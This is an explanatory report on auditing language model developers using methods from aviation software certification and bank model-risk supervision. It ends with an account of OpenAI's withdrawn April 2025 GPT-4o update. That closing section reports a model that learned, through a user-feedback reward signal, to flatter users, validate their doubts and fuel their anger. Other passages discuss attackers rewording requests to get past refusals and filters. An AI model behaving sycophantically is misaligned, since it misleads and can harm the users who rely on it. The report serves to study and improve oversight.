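*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains that, at level A, the manufacturer must maintain traceability in both directions across system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. Code that serves no requirement is extraneous, and the auditor reports it as a finding even if it works.

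Under DO-178C, evidence has to demonstrate the property the manufacturer cites it for and withstand review by someone other than its author. An aviation reviewer would probably reject Developer B's test of 200 direct requests in English, because it does not show how the model responds when people rephrase their requests.

### What four tests prove about one decision

Suppose the low-level requirement is that the spoilers deploy if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning:

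deploy = armed ∧ (weight ∨ spinning)

This decision has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for Level A. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that the tests must show each condition changing the outcome on its own.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
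| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spinning, and the outcome changes in each pair. At level C, test 1 alone would be enough, since it runs the statement that sends the command. At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can achieve MC/DC. But according to *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a review of research on software testing, engineers find such tests hard to write by hand when the logic is complex.

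Although these tests show that every condition affects the result, the code can still be wrong. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so if the programmer forgets the brackets, the program computes (armed ∧ weight) ∨ spinning. This version gives the correct answer in all four tests and still achieves full MC/DC. It gives the wrong answer when the spoilers are not armed and the wheels are spinning with no weight on them, as they are just after take-off.

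Under DO-178C, testers therefore derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage only to find what those tests missed. A tester whose requirements include "never in flight" would test a take-off and find the error. Coverage measurement reveals different problems, such as code that no test has run because no requirement calls for it.

Neither method helps if the requirement is wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. It touched down on one side first and its wheels slid on the water, so for nine seconds it did not meet the software's conditions for being on the ground. The software followed its requirements and kept the spoilers down during that time. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

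### One line of code with two behaviours

Now suppose a tiny neural network decides whether the aircraft is on the ground. It receives *x*₁ = 1 if there is weight on the wheels and *x*₂ = 1 if the wheels are spinning, and otherwise zeros. Its code contains a single decision:

on ground if 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *b* > 0

Training sets the number *b*. The table gives the result for two possible values.

| Weight | Spinning | Sum if *b* = −1 | On ground? | Sum if *b* = −3 | On ground? |
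|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | No | −3 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | −1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 1 | Yes |

With *b* = −1 either sensor is enough, and with *b* = −3 both are required, which would delay the spoilers on a wet runway. The code is the same in both versions, and its decision has only one condition, so two tests achieve full MC/DC, for example one with both inputs at 0 and one with both at 1. Both versions pass those two tests.

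A language model calculates its output using billions of learned weights. The computer runs the same operations in much the same order for almost any input, so answering one question about the weather runs nearly all of the code. Some models send each piece of text through only part of the network, but learned weights also determine which part. A tester could therefore report full code coverage in an afternoon without sending any dangerous requests.

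DO-178C also requires manufacturers to verify the values in data files that affect how a program behaves. For example, an engineer can verify the wheel speed at which a program treats the aircraft as landed, because a document gives the speed and the reason for it. Engineers cannot verify the weights in a language model this way, because no document gives their correct values.

Traceability fails for the same reason. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the standard they are drafting together, lists this among the gaps in current certification. Their joint committee had first reviewed the existing standards, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes that review as an analysis of how and why they "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

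*Fifty Years* proposes keeping part of the method by applying it to the documents that govern a model, such as the hidden instructions a developer gives it. Its author, Christo Zietsman, is promoting his own framework for such documents, but the idea is useful. An auditor could require every written aim for a model to have at least one test, and every test to serve an aim. If a developer's policy forbids help with stalking and no test covers stalking, the auditor would see the gap immediately. These links would connect aims to tests without tracing either to the model's weights, so they would reveal untested aims but not unwanted abilities that no aim mentions. In aviation, tracing the code back to the requirements reveals such unwanted functions.

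### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaces the missing links with what it calls learning assurance. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that a manufacturer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The learned component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data, and remain robust. Requirements still apply to the system as a whole, but below that level the auditor focuses on the data and the training rather than the code.

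The manufacturer first describes the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the learned component is supposed to work. For a camera system that recognises runways, these might include the distance, the angle of approach, the light and the weather. The manufacturer then collects data that represents the whole domain. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, reports EASA as saying that organisations will have to trace their data, control its quality, label it where necessary and keep the data sets independent of each other. An auditor could ask how many training images were taken in fog, and check that no test images came from the same flights as the training images.

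*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the latest version of EASA's paper, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot explain which rule produced an output can at least establish that the input lay within conditions the manufacturer declared and tested. This link is weaker, so EASA limits where manufacturers may use learned components. Under the 2024 paper, EASA would at first accept supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers, only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It also doesn't allow a certified component to keep learning in service.

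The standards for AI developers have no such limits on severity. Under a rule like EASA's, a developer that rated help with weapons as potentially catastrophic could not rely on trained refusals alone to prevent it, however good its test results were.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had not yet responded to them in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted a third version of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August. The blog post reports that the draft describes artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present, and would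 allow language models only with strict limits on severity and careful evaluation.

EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, that is supposed to supply an industry process. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026.

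According to the 2025 presentation, the first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, up to level C. For air traffic control, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit. An analysis of reinforcement learning, which developers routinely use to train language models, is due in mid-2027. A developer therefore could not apply the first edition to a typical language model.

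One principle in the draft would help an auditor of such a developer. The committee writes that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds come from an assessment of what an error would do to the aircraft. Developer B, by contrast, could choose its own 90% pass mark under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Counting the situations in a domain

EASA expects tests to cover the whole operational design domain, but even a modest domain contains a great many situations. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) worked through an example at the German Aerospace Center. Their system, VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe its domain: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft,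 the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous advice.

The researchers divided each variable into intervals, for example 100 steps of altitude and 60 of one second each. The number of combinations is

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000

They then reduced the number of combinations to 192,000 by holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and leaving out the previous advice. With *t* seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the aircraft can come within 100 feet of each other only if their present difference in altitude is at most 100 + (3,200/60)*t* feet. They excluded encounters beyond that limit and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

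The team's existing simulations contained 1.97 million data points but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The researchers had not designed the simulations for coverage, and their method lists the missing cases, which engineers can then simulate. But by far the largest reduction in the number of combinations came from assuming that the intruder flies level. If other aircraft can climb and descend, as they do in real traffic, most of the removed combinations become relevant again.

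Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a combination counts as covered once a single data point falls within it, whether or not the advice was right. Domain coverage therefore has the same weakness as code coverage. It is still more useful for a learned system, because the combinations describe the world in which the system operates rather than the program that runs it.

A general-purpose language model has no such domain, because its input can be text on any subject. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just twenty tokens, about the length of a short sentence. Most are nonsense, but testers can't use laws of motion to identify the ones they can leave out. They also can't divide text into intervals and assume that neighbouring inputs are alike, since "How do I kill a process?" differs by only one word from "How do I kill a person?"

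A developer can declare a model's domain by forbidding certain subjects in its terms of use, but people can still type about them. An aircraft system can monitor its altitude and hand control to the pilot when it leaves its domain. A language model would need a classifier to recognise forbidden subjects, and the classifier would be another learned component with the same problem. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in Halldale's article that AI systems may invent a solution at the limit of their domain without alerting the user.

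Companies that build products on a language model can set a bounded domain of use more easily than the model's developer can. An airline that uses a model only to find passages in its maintenance manuals can list the aircraft types, manuals and kinds of question it covers, and refuse everything else. An audit of that application can be limited to this domain, but an audit of the developer's model still has to consider every other use.

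### Three thousand tests and a billion requests

Without a list of situations to cover, testers have to rely on samples. By the calculation in the Background section, if 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a service that receives a billion requests a day could still fail a million times a day.

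That figure depends on the type of failure. An invented fact can occur in almost any answer, so the full billion requests may be relevant, but a model can fail to refuse only when a request is dangerous. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the service receives 100,000 of them a day, and the same bound allows 100 harmful answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the model would have to handle about 300,000 dangerous test requests without a failure.

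Aviation has the same difficulty in a more extreme form, because regulators expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. DO-178C therefore relies heavily on reviewing requirements, design and code, so that engineers can gain confidence by reading software they could never test for long enough. Engineers mostly cannot read a language model in this way, so they lack that second source of confidence where the tests are weakest.

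The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword each one many times. If the results of rewordings resemble each other with correlation ρ, a rule from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of versions of each scenario. For 3,000 trials made from 100 scenarios in 30 versions, even a weak correlation of 0.1 leaves an effective 770 trials, and the bound rises to about 0.4%. If all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the tester really has 100 trials and a bound of 3%. An auditor should therefore ask how many different scenarios a test contains as well as how many prompts.

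Hostile users cause a bigger problem. Even someone who tried 1,000 unrelated prompts against a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and adjust their next attempt. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and publish it for thousands of other people to copy. The failures are then no longer rare or independent, even though the model has not changed.

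The 0.1% is an average over the requests in the test, but an attacker needs only the worst one and, unlike turbulence acting on a wing, will search for the weak point. For deliberate misuse, an auditor learns more from how much time and skill a team of specialists needed to break the model than from the failure rate in a random sample.

### Standards for the whole life cycle

Conventional engineering audits can still cover the parts of a developer's work that people write down. Three international standards list the processes a project should carry out from the first idea to retirement, but they do not set levels of performance.

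| Standard | Subject | What an auditor of a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 | Systems, including hardware, software and people | Whether the developer derived requirements for the model, filters and monitoring from the needs of users and others, and planned how to withdraw old models |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 | Software | Whether it tested the training and serving code, controlled versions and resolved reported faults |
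| ISO/IEC 5338 | AI systems | Whether it has processes for acquiring knowledge, preparing data and validating the model continuously after release |

Under 15288, for example, an auditor might find that the developer relies on a filter to stop dangerous answers but has no written requirement for what happens when the filter is overloaded. The engineers may have designed the service to keep running in that case by letting answers through unfiltered. The auditor can find this ordinary design fault without knowing anything about the model's weights.

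The training code is also ordinary software. Suppose a fault in the program that loads examples drops every French example of a refusal. The resulting model might answer dangerous questions in French, and testers who work in English would not notice. An auditor using 12207 can ask for the requirement that the program deliver every example, the test of that requirement, and the exact version of the code that produced the released weights. ISO/IEC 5338 builds on the other two standards, and an auditor using it can also ask about the data, such as who checked that the French examples were good.

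Aviation's rules for tools would be a useful addition to audits of language model developers. These developers often use one model to grade another's answers because there are too many for people to read. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, explains that a tool may not need to be qualified, or formally shown to be fit for its purpose, if somebody independently verifies everything it produces. If a safety activity relies on the tool's output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this standard, a developer that relies on automated grades to decide whether to release a model should first show how often the grader accepts a dangerous answer.

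*Fifty Years* adds the related aviation rule for changes. If the tool changes, the manufacturer must analyse the effects and requalify whatever the change affects. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the manufacturer must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. Under this rule, a developer that switched to a newer grading model could not compare new scores with earlier ones until it had analysed the effects of the switch and requalified whatever was affected.

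### The Boeing 737 MAX

These methods depend on honest and competent judgements about severity. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer's own employees made many of those judgements. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

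MCAS did what Boeing had specified. It relied on one sensor at a time, and during development Boeing had increased how far it could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, the severity that corresponds to level C, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to a September 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

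The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 internal survey, which the committee published, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA officials did not fully understand MCAS, because Boeing's documents did not present the expanded function and its risks as a whole.

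The FAA delegates checks to manufacturers' employees because it could never employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and flying became much safer during the decades when those employees did such work. But Boeing could influence both the classification that determined how much scrutiny MCAS received and the careers of the people who checked it. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each employee who does this work and penalises interference with it.

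Developers of language models also mostly assess the severity of their own risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the record of other industries as a reason to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". An auditor who has learned from the 737 MAX would start with the severity classification and ask what has changed since the company made it. If a developer assessed a model as a writing assistant and later let it run programs and spend money, it has made the model more powerful, much as Boeing did with MCAS.

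### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries deal with incomplete specifications by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Because no general rulebook could cover every platform, operators have to identify the dangers of their own installation and argue to the regulator that they have dealt with them.

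A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model does not give meaningful help to people who want to make a biological weapon. It then divides that claim into smaller ones, for example that the model refuses nearly all requests for such help, that a filter catches most of the answers that get through, and that staff will notice and block persistent attackers. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and the safety case has to state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Some developers now publish risk reports that resemble safety cases in this respect.

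This form suits language models because it does not require a complete list of correct behaviours, and it gives the auditor a specific argument to challenge. Suppose Developer A, whose model answered 12 of 2,000 dangerous requests, adds a filter that catches 95% of dangerous answers in a separate test. In its safety case, the developer multiplies the 0.6% of requests that the model answers by the 5% of answers that the filter misses, for a total of 0.03%. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a coded wording that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. The auditor can check by putting the 12 answers through the filter. If it catches only six, the measured total is 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%, ten times the developer's figure.

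A safety case works badly when the people writing it are already convinced of the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined the work. A reviewer who only checked that the safety case existed would have missed these problems.

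Even a carefully written safety case covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Auditors can reduce this weakness by asking a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, then comparing the two cases. They can also insist that the safety case have an expiry date. In the nuclear industry, according to *Fifty Years*, a safety case must remain valid for the whole life of a system, and a change in how the system operates triggers a new review. For a language model, such a change might be a new tool, a new group of users or a published method of getting past its refusals, so a developer might have to revise its safety case several times between audits.

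## Bank supervisors' rules for statistical models

US bank supervisors had been examining credit scores for more than twenty years when aviation engineers started work on a standard for learned software in 2019. A credit score estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Statisticians use the records of past loans to work out how much a missed payment should count against an applicant, rather than deciding it in advance. The supervisors' method therefore never relied on a complete specification of the model's behaviour.

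The best-known version of that method is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures deposits, replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 keeps most of the method but excludes generative AI, including language models.

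### From inventory to monitoring

Under the 2011 guidance, a model is a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm when people base decisions on wrong estimates or misuse correct ones. A score that is accurate for car loans becomes risky if a bank uses it for mortgages.

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes an inventory of all the models a bank uses or is developing. Validators review each important model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions, choice of data and early tests. They also compare the model's estimates with what happened (outcomes analysis). The bank keeps monitoring the model because customers, products and markets change. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. A bank that urgently needs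 a model before then should tell users about its limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The guiding principle is effective challenge, which the 2011 guidance defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses depend on the model's launch, and they have no influence if nobody has to respond to their reports. The guidance also warns against relying on complaints from users, who rarely object to a model that benefits them. For example, a loan officer paid by loan volume has no reason to report a credit score that leads the bank to approve too many applicants.

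SR 26-2 puts less weight on separating validators from developers. It treats the rigour of the review as more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, although they still need enough independence to stay objective. Internal auditors generally judge whether the validation was rigorous and whether the bank followed its own policies, rather than repeating the validation.

### Validating a credit score

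Suppose a bank wants to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will fall 90 days behind on a loan within two years. It fits this formula to past loans:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of payments missed in the past year, and the computer finds the weights *b* that best fit the past loans. A developer also fits a language model's weights to data, but the bank's model may have only fifteen weights, and a validator can read each one. If the weight for missed payments is 0.7, each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by *e*^0.7, or about 2. If higher earners came out as riskier, the validator would ask why and might find a mistake in the data.

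The validator also checks whether the past borrowers resemble today's applicants, and tests the formula on loans made after those used to fit it. Two years after launch, the bank can compare its estimates with actual defaults. The figures here are invented.

| Estimated risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 4% | 5,000 | 200 | 212 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 290 |

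If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults in the last row has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13. The 90 extra defaults are almost seven times that, so chance is a poor explanation. The gaps in the other rows are small enough to ignore. The score ranks borrowers correctly but underestimates the risk of the weakest group. At an average loss of $5,000 per default, the extra defaults cost the bank $450,000 that it had not planned for. Borrowers do not really default independently, since a recession affects many of them at once, so the validator would look at the economy before concluding that the score's weights are wrong.

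Even here, outcomes analysis misses some errors, because the bank learns only whether people who received a loan repaid it. If the score wrongly rejects good borrowers, the table contains no evidence of those mistakes.

Two years is also a long time to wait for bad news. Banks therefore watch whether the mix of applicants is changing, often with an index that compares the share of applicants in each risk band when the bank built the model (*s*) with the share now (*t*):

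Σ (*t* − *s*) ln(*t*/*s*)

If the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 35%, 30% and 35%, the index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

### The same steps on a language model

Suppose the bank rents a language model to answer customers' questions in its app. The inventory is still straightforward as long as the bank lists each use separately. The same model might also summarise loan applications and sort complaints, and sorting complaints well is little evidence that it summarises applications well.

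Reviewing conceptual soundness is harder because a validator cannot check billions of weights one by one. For models whose theory is difficult to evaluate, SR 26-2 suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. A bank could apply the second idea to language models by giving two of them the same 500 questions, but it would learn only which one is better, and both might be unfit for the job.

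The next problem is the target variable, the quantity a model is supposed to predict. For the credit score, it is default within two years. A language model is pre-trained to predict the next piece of text, so it can predict how a typical web page explains early repayment fees and still be wrong about this bank's fees. The bank wants its customers to get correct answers, so it has to define its own target and decide what counts as an outcome for each task.

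| Task | Possible outcome to compare with | When the bank knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Sort complaints into twelve categories | The category chosen by a trained employee | The same day |
| Say whether early repayment costs a fee | The customer's contract | When somebody checks |
| Summarise a loan application | Whether the summary omits anything that would change the decision | After a second person reads the whole file |
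| Advise a customer who cannot pay | How the customer fares afterwards | Perhaps never |

A validator can treat the complaints task much like credit scoring. The payment system records a loan default without anyone having to judge it, but outcomes further down the table depend increasingly on somebody's judgement, which can be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain an error. A grader catches 15 of them but also marks 2% of the 980 correct answers as wrong, which adds about 20. The bank then reports an error rate of 3.5% when the true rate is 2%, and more than half of the answers it counts as errors are correct.

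The 2011 guidance also recommends deliberate conservatism in some cases. For example, a bank unsure of its 10% estimate can plan for 12%. A language model's written advice contains no such number to raise, so the nearest equivalent is to restrict the model's use, for instance by sending every question about financial hardship to an employee.

Monitoring is easier to apply to language models. The bank can sort questions by topic and use the same index to see whether customers have started asking about new things. But unlike a credit score, which can stay fixed while the world changes, a rented language model may change too. If errors rise in a month when the bank launched a new savings account and the developer updated the model, the bank will not know which caused the rise. It can find out by testing each new version on the same set of old questions before customers use it.

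### What a bank can see of a vendor's model

SR 26-2 applies the same principles to models that banks buy as to models they build. Even if the seller keeps its code, data and methods secret, the bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and compare its output with outcomes over time. A seller of credit scores can help by disclosing what it counted as a default, which borrowers it studied, and how well the score separated those who repaid from those who did not.

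A developer of language models can't answer as briefly. It may publish a summary of the training data and scores on general tests, but those scores don't measure how the model handles questions about the bank's mortgages. The bank also can't check whether its test questions were in the training data, so questions its staff write for the test and never publish are better evidence than questions from its public help pages.

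A bank that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself can keep the version fixed, but it still does not know how the developer chose the training data or which failures the developer found before release.

### Why the agencies excluded generative AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a credit score made with machine learning but not to a chatbot. A footnote explains that generative and agentic models are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a further reason in her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may require a different approach.

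The wording of the 2011 guidance supports her, because it covers only methods with quantitative output. A letter to a customer is not an estimate, even though the model writes it by estimating the probability of each next token. The footnote's reason, rapid change, is less convincing. It is a good argument for revising guidance often, but banks are using these models now.

The agencies also relaxed the rules for models that remain covered. They expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. Banks are supposed to choose controls for generative AI through their own risk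 management. In April the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, but the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no such request by 2 December.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new term for AI, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure and by how much it may do without human involvement, rather than by its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

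The OCC's framework does not bind banks. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management, the excluded method, "may be instructive" if banks adapt them to output that varies and to models that vendors keep updating. Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm and that an average error rate would not reveal.

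Others wanted the agencies to keep more of the method. Before the change, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, argued that the principles should apply to banks' AI and to the vendors who supply it, but complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, says he believes that examiners already have tools for ensuring AI operates safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance may be impractical but holds that banks must still face the risks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI in September, according to Pape (2026), in *State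 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The two sides disagree less than the exclusion of generative AI suggests. A statement of purpose, independent criticism and monitoring are useful for any model. Outcomes analysis is possible only for tasks that have an outcome to compare with the model's output. A rule that covered language models when they sort complaints, and required other safeguards when they give advice, would fit the evidence better than one that included or excluded all generative AI.

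### What could move to the developer

If 500 banks rent the same language model, each may have a team trying to work out from the same public documents how the model was trained. The developer, which already knows, could do part of the validation once and give every bank the results.

| Step | Developer's part | Bank's part |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every released version and its known limits | Every use of the model |
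| Conceptual soundness | Training data, design choices and rejected alternatives | Whether the model suits the task |
| Effective challenge | Validators who can delay a release | Validators who can refuse a use |
| Outcomes analysis | Tests on common tasks | Graded answers to its own customers |
| Monitoring | Notice of updates, and faults that any customer reports | Its own tests on each new version |

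Effective challenge would be the most valuable part of the bank rules to apply to developers, because a bank can only decline a model or restrict its use, while the developer's own validators could get it retrained. An auditor could ask for every objection the validators raised in the past year and check what the developer did about each one. If they raised many and the developer changed nothing, they probably lack influence, and if they raised none, the auditor should look into their incentives and competence.

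The developer can also more easily notice faults that affect many banks. In their guidance, supervisors already ask each bank to consider what happens when several of its models share the same data or assumptions. Hundreds of banks may rent the same language model, with the same data and assumptions, so an error about a new tax rule could appear in all their apps at the same time. Each bank would receive only a few complaints, but the developer could recognize a common fault if its contracts required banks to report serious errors.

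Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, reports that the FDIC is in early talks with trade groups about a body to certify technology vendors that pass voluntary checks. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) recommends that regulators support such efforts. It also names the Bank Service Company Act, which lets federal agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks, as a longer-term way to hold vendors accountable.

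Under guidance on outside suppliers that the agencies proposed in September, banks would remain liable for what those suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The public can comment until 16 December (Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)). Under the proposal, a certificate would not shift liability away from the bank, so the bank would have good reason to read the developer's validation report closely and ask which of the bank's uses the tests left out.

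## A withdrawn GPT-4o update and five experiments: what a review of procedures can miss

Bank supervisors want a model's internal critics to have enough influence to get it changed. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update anyway because its tests looked good and trial users liked it, then withdrew it within days because the model had started flattering users. OpenAI's two accounts of the case are frank, but it wrote both with hindsight, so they are better evidence of what its staff did than of why the model changed.

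### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

OpenAI often develops many small adjustments to a model's training, tests them independently, then combines them in one model and evaluates it. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

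In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. One change in the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For example, a user might present a poor business plan, and the model could answer frankly or flatter the user. Training adds the two signals together, each multiplied by its weight.

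| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count 10% | Total if thumbs count 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Training switches from favouring the frank answer to favouring the flattering one when the thumbs-up/thumbs-down signal counts for more than 25%, even though no one has written an instruction to flatter.

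OpenAI's usual checks began with automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company also tested the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. Expert testers talked to the model at length, in what staff call a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

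The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and decided to launch the update.

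The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

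OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions or indirect measures. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions early and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

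### What an audit of the procedures could have found

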